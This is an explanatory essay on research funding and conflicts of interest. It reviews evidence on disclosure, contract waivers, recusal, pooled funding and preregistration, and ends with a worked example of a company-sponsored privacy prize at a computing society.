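A critic can use funding to explain away any disagreement, by saying that a funded professor defends a company because it pays her and that an unfunded one defends it because she hopes for a grant. In Competition Policy International's *On Disclosure And Conflicts of Interests*, the competition lawyer Pablo Ibáñez Colomo complains that without clear rules on disclosure, opponents can discredit any view by saying "it must be because someone is paying you". Critics can guard against this by saying in advance which conclusions they would accept as honest from the professor. If they cannot name any, they are not using funding as evidence, because they would make the same accusation whatever she concluded.

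People who point to someone's funding can be biased too. In Bet On It's *The Fantasyland of Conflict of Interest*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes readers who ignore his arguments and tell him that the Koch brothers, billionaire donors to libertarian causes, fund him. He replies that ideology and friendship bias researchers more than money does, and that a social scientist's politics predict the findings more than 90 per cent of the time. He gives no source for that figure. In the survey, money reduced participants' trust by 27 per cent and political ties by 17 per cent, but those figures measure suspicion rather than actual bias. Caplan is right that critics have stakes too, which is a reason to examine more kinds of interest, but money can still do harm. One commenter on his post defended the existing rules as practical, because a grant is much easier to define than an ideology or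 a friend.

A company's interest can coincide with the truth. The maker of a safe product has as much reason to hire experts as the maker of a harmful one, so the hiring alone is weak evidence about the product. Google gained from net neutrality and supported scholars who favoured it, but the policy might still have been a good one. The New Republic describes an experiment in which doctors read research reports that were identical except that some listed industry funding. The doctors rated those studies as less rigorous, though the funding label should not have changed their view of the rigour because the methods were described identically. They could reasonably have trusted the results less, since a company might have left other trials unpublished. According to Barrios and colleagues, the doctors were also only half as willing to prescribe a drug after an industry-funded trial as after a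 government-funded one. Funding is relevant to that decision because prescribing relies on trust, although a doctor who is too cautious may deny patients a good drug.

Finally, nearly every competent expert may have a financial tie. In a speech that Barrios and colleagues quote, Jonathan Kanter, then head of antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, complained that it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". A reader who rejects everyone with a tie may be left with people who know the subject less well. Goldman notes that both experts in a dispute often have interests, but a listener can still use information about those interests if one expert is clearly more compromised than the other.

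Opposing ties can even be useful. Suppose the company's expert from the worked example faces an equally biased expert paid by a campaign group, who says "harmful" about 95 per cent of harmful products and 60 per cent of safe ones. If each expert sides with their funder, the verdicts cancel out and the probability of harm returns to 50 per cent. But if both say "safe", and they reached their views separately, it falls to 7 per cent, almost as low as after the same verdict from two independent experts.

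## Which safeguards make a funded body's judgment more trustworthy?

A body can make its judgment more trustworthy by disclosing company money, limiting what the funder may do, keeping people with conflicts of interest out of decisions, or refusing the money altogether. Each safeguard works against some kinds of influence and not others. For example, disclosure may warn readers about motivated reasoning, but it doesn't reveal which questions went unstudied because no funder wanted to pay for them.

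### Whether readers use a disclosure

Disclosure takes little effort, since authors need only add a few lines about who paid them. It protects readers only if they then change how much they believe, and in medicine some do. In a study summarised by Barrios and colleagues, Leuz and colleagues (2023) examined more than 17,000 articles in seven prominent medical journals. Articles with disclosed industry ties received more citations than others, perhaps because drug companies seek out better researchers. To account for this, the team looked at a University of Chicago programme that selects important new research for family doctors. A disclosed tie made an article 7 to 16.5 per cent less likely to be selected. When a change in journal policy led an author to disclose a tie, citations to that author's earlier work also fell.

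Those experts adjusted, though the study cannot show whether they adjusted enough. Peer reviewers apparently did not adjust at all. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. Only some reviewers received the authors' conflict-of-interest statements. On a five-point scale, the average score was 2.74 with the statements and 2.70 without. For manuscripts whose authors had reported a conflict, it was 2.96 with the statements and 2.85 without. The confidence interval for that second difference rules out the statements having lowered scores by more than 0.05 points.

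The reviewers said that conflicts mattered and that they could correct for them, but when asked what score they would have given in the other group, they hardly changed their answers. The economists and members of the public who reported losing trust in such papers knew what their survey was about, whereas the reviewers were doing their ordinary work, one paper at a time. The trial is therefore probably the better guide to what disclosure achieves at a journal.

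Disclosure also depends on authors' honesty. In the survey, 95 per cent of economists thought their own disclosures had been adequate or mostly adequate, but only 2 per cent gave an unqualified yes when asked whether economists in general disclose adequately. Barrios and colleagues blame weak enforcement, because journals rarely punish authors for omissions. Journals could check authors' statements against public records, as researchers did when they counted ties in social media research.

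### What disclosure does to the adviser

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can make the advice worse. In their experiment, 147 students either estimated the value of six jars of coins or advised the estimators. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators whose advisers earned more for high guesses read about this conflict in large bold type under the suggestion.

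| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

When the conflict was disclosed, advisers' suggestions rose by $4.00, but the gap between suggestion and guess widened by only about $2.50, so estimators discounted the advice too little. The average guess after disclosure almost matched the jars' average value of $18.16, but individual guesses were further from the truth than when the conflict was hidden. The differences in earnings between the two conditions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

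Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Some may have expected estimators to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate. Others may have felt that a warning made exaggeration acceptable, which the researchers call moral licensing.

Because the students tended to undervalue the jars, inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment that avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. A later replication also found that disclosure made advice more biased, although it found little effect on recipients' estimates.

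These advisers earned money each time they misled someone, whereas a professor with a company grant earns nothing directly when a reader believes a paper. The danger is therefore greater for consultants and expert witnesses. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could reduce or increase bias, depending on whether advisers thought the setting called for putting clients or themselves first.

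The advisers in the coin experiment also could not avoid their conflict of interest, so Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when advisers can. Their advisers knew how many dots were filled in on a large grid, while the people they advised saw only a corner of it. When every adviser had a financial reason to push the guess upwards, disclosure backfired again. Suggestions averaged 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 without it. In the next experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. Without disclosure, 63 per cent accepted the conflict, but only 33 per cent did when they knew they would have to reveal it. The share of people who guessed within ten dots of the right answer rose from 14 to 35 per cent with disclosure. In a third experiment, 39 per cent of advisers accepted the conflict without disclosure and 16 per cent with it.

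This is encouraging because academics can usually decline a company's money. A disclosure rule may do more good by discouraging researchers from accepting gifts than by warning readers afterwards. But the advisers gave up only a few dollars by refusing, while a laboratory head who turns down a grant may have to let a doctoral student go.

### Contract terms

Disclosing that a company supplied the data doesn't show whether the company could change or stop the paper. Readers in the survey trusted a paper much less when the company could review the results, and slightly more when it had waived that right. Chicago Booth Review's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research* (2025) treats this as an argument for more disclosure as well as fewer conflicts. A waiver raised trust by 19 per cent among leading economists and 23 per cent among other economists, but by only 3 per cent among the public,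 which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Economists probably know that companies often ask to review papers, so they learn something from a waiver, while other readers may never have suspected it.

Barrios and colleagues want journals to reject any paper that a data provider could review for reasons other than confidentiality. They also want journals to require authors to publish their data agreements, except perhaps the payment terms. These contracts are often secret, sometimes even from people at the university who work with the data. A common rule would give researchers more leverage in negotiations, because they could tell a company that no good journal would accept its terms. However, some companies would stop sharing data.

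A waiver also leaves the company free to choose which data it shares. Barrios and colleagues quote leaked messages from Uber about an academic who had completed a commissioned study and wanted data for an unpaid, independent one. Executives feared losing editorial control, but a senior colleague saw little risk because "we also decide what data we share with him". An agreement would protect readers better if it listed the relevant data the company holds as well as the data it supplies. Otherwise the researchers, like the academics in Meta's election studies, cannot ask for data they do not know about.

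### Recusal

Recusal means that someone with a stake in a decision takes no part in it. It addresses bias among people who judge others' work, such as editors, prize juries and committee members. There is little direct evidence that it improves decisions, but experiments on bias suggest how to design it. The forensic experts who scored offenders' files could not detect their own bias, so a person's own sense of being impartial is a poor test of whether to step aside. A chair or outside officer should decide, using a written rule about money and dates.

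There is also a reason for committee members with a conflict of interest to leave the room instead of declaring it and staying. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which disclosure could lower people's trust in advice yet increase the pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests. A member who says "my laboratory depends on this company" and then argues for the company's proposal may put colleagues in the same position.

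Recusal is easy when most members have no ties to sponsors. On FAccT's steering committee, for example, three-quarters of the members had no links to frequent sponsors and could still have voted if the others had recused themselves. Recusal becomes impractical in a small specialty where nearly everyone competent has worked with the same few companies.

Recusal can also miss the person who controls the decision. In the boiler-code dispute, removing only the vice president of the company that stood to gain would not have changed the ruling, because he had already planned it with the chairman who wrote it. Recusal also does not address selection by funders, because an editor trained in a company-friendly method may have no ties to declare.

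### Pooled and arm's-length funding

Companies can pay into a common fund and let someone else choose who receives the money. This should weaken selection by funders, and it removes a researcher's reason to please a particular company. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest that universities might let industry fund national funding bodies or whole departments but not individual researchers.

The US National Science Foundation tried something similar with Amazon, in a $20 million research programme on fairness in AI. The foundation chose the recipients through its usual peer review. Amazon had no vote but could still influence the subject. A programme on fairness funds work on making algorithms fairer, and much less work on whether anyone should use them at all. Arm's-length funding is therefore better at keeping funders from choosing the researchers than at keeping them from steering the research agenda.

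Social Science One, a project that the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily launched in 2018, went further. Facebook agreed to supply data on the links its users shared, without any right to approve papers before publication. Charitable foundations paid for the research, and the Social Science Research Council, an independent non-profit, ran the peer review, so Facebook neither funded the researchers nor chose them. But the researchers still depended on Facebook for data. The company took much longer than planned to deliver it, citing users' privacy, and in 2019 the foundations began to withdraw. Facebook released a large dataset in 2020, and in 2021 it emerged that the figures had left out about half of its American users.

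The people who control a pooled fund can also have favourites, as when the ethics fund at MIT and Harvard gave most of its money to its two hosts. The tobacco industry's research council looked independent while the industry's lawyers ran it. A lottery among competent applicants would limit favouritism, and random grants also hindered the company in one simulation of selection, but it would sometimes pass over the best proposal.

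### Registering the work in advance

Preregistration means publishing a study's plan, including its main outcome, before collecting the data. Researchers then cannot quietly switch to whichever outcome looks best, and outsiders can see which planned studies were never published.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57 per cent), but in only 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent). The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and registration was associated with null results. But ordinary heart treatment had also improved, which would make it harder for a new drug to add any benefit. Because the institute, not a company, was the main funder, the study is better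 evidence about researchers' freedom to choose their outcomes than about industry money.

Other comparisons are less encouraging. According to *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, even after allowing for industry sponsorship. Companies may have registered their most promising trials first. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* reports that preregistered studies had larger samples but no fewer positive results.

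Registered reports are a stricter version, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. In one comparison, 353 researchers assessed 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers, and rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and no less novel, according to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*. Registered reports also tend to contain fewer positive findings.

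A public register of the expert opinions that companies commission would let readers see how many each company had left unpublished. It would record commissions because an ethicist cannot usefully preregister an argument. Companies would have little reason to join unless regulators or journals refused to consider unregistered opinions. The register also would not help with questions on which a company never commissions an opinion.

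### Separation and refusal

Abdalla and Abdalla propose a stricter code for research on AI ethics, separate from traditional computer science departments. Companies could still fund technical work, but people who claim to study technology's effects on society would have to be financially independent of those companies. This would address the dependence that comes from sharing a budget, and perhaps researchers' gradual adoption of a funder's way of seeing a problem. As an immediate step, they want every researcher to post complete funding information online.

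They worry about bodies such as the Vector Institute in Toronto, which gets about a third of its money from industry. They complain that it has been largely silent about ethical problems caused by its funders, though they accept that the funding may not be the reason. Separation has a drawback here too, because ethicists who no longer work alongside engineers may understand the systems less well. It also doesn't provide independent funding, since an ethics centre that leaves a computer science department still needs a donor, and the largest donors may have made their fortunes in technology.

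Bodies that refuse company money avoid direct pressure from funders, but they have less access and work at a smaller scale. Abdalla and Abdalla think critical work is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets, and they want legislation to compel companies to give unaffiliated academics that access. Members of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, who take no money from Big Tech, report the same difficulty.

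Refusing funding can greatly limit an organization's scale, depending on how strict the refusal is. If the AI evaluator Transluce had followed METR in refusing donations from employees of the leading AI companies, it would have lost more than a third of its 2025 revenue. It might have had to pay its staff less or hire fewer people, while the companies it evaluates could offer them much more. Even METR's strict policy leaves some dependence, because METR still accepts free tokens.

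### A sponsored prize

Suppose a computing society with 20,000 members receives an offer from a company that earns most of its revenue from targeted advertising. The company would pay $100,000 a year for five years to fund a prize for research on online privacy. The prize would carry the company's name, and one of the company's scientists would sit on the jury. Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding* concern conferences, but most also suit a prize. The society could ask these questions in order and stop at the first answer it cannot accept.

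1. Is this a company whose money the society would take for any purpose? The society should settle its limits before an offer arrives, when nobody is thinking about a particular cheque. EAAMO, an ACM conference on equity and access, reserves the right to decline or return money that does not fit its mission. A European privacy conference, CPDP, stopped accepting sponsorship from the data company Palantir in 2016 after a speaker withdrew and called the arrangement "privacy-washing".
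2. Would the society want this prize if someone else were paying? If not, the company is setting its agenda. The wording matters as well. Abdalla and Abdalla describe a workshop organised by Google researchers that concentrated on protecting data from attackers and paid less attention to privacy as a human right. A prize defined in the same way would never go to a study of how much data the sponsor itself collects, so the society should write the description.
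3. Who chooses the winner? The company's scientist should not sit on the jury, and jurors with recent ties to the company should step aside. The society also has to decide whether the company's employees can win. Excluding them would shut out some good researchers, but a privacy award from an advertising company to its own staff would convince few people.
4. What does the company receive, and will the society publish the terms? Members should be able to see the amount, the benefits and the full agreement before nominations open. In 2021 several speakers withdrew from a conference at the University of California, Los Angeles, after learning that the Koch Foundation had sponsored its host. Researchers should have the same chance to stay away from a prize.
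5. Could the society afford to offend the company? Yearly payments give the company a chance to withdraw every year, so the society should ask for the whole $500,000 at the start. It should also add up everything else the company pays for, because a modest prize may come on top of a large conference sponsorship.
6. Does the society have anything to say about the company's business? If a committee is drafting a statement on targeted advertising, the society should finish and publish it before signing.

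Suppose the company agrees to pay in advance, publish the contract and give up the jury seat, but insists on keeping its name on the prize. It would lose most of its influence over who wins, but it could still associate itself with privacy research for five years, which may be what it wanted to buy. The society should offer a neutral name and decline the money if the company refuses. The society could then fund the prize itself for $5 per member a year.
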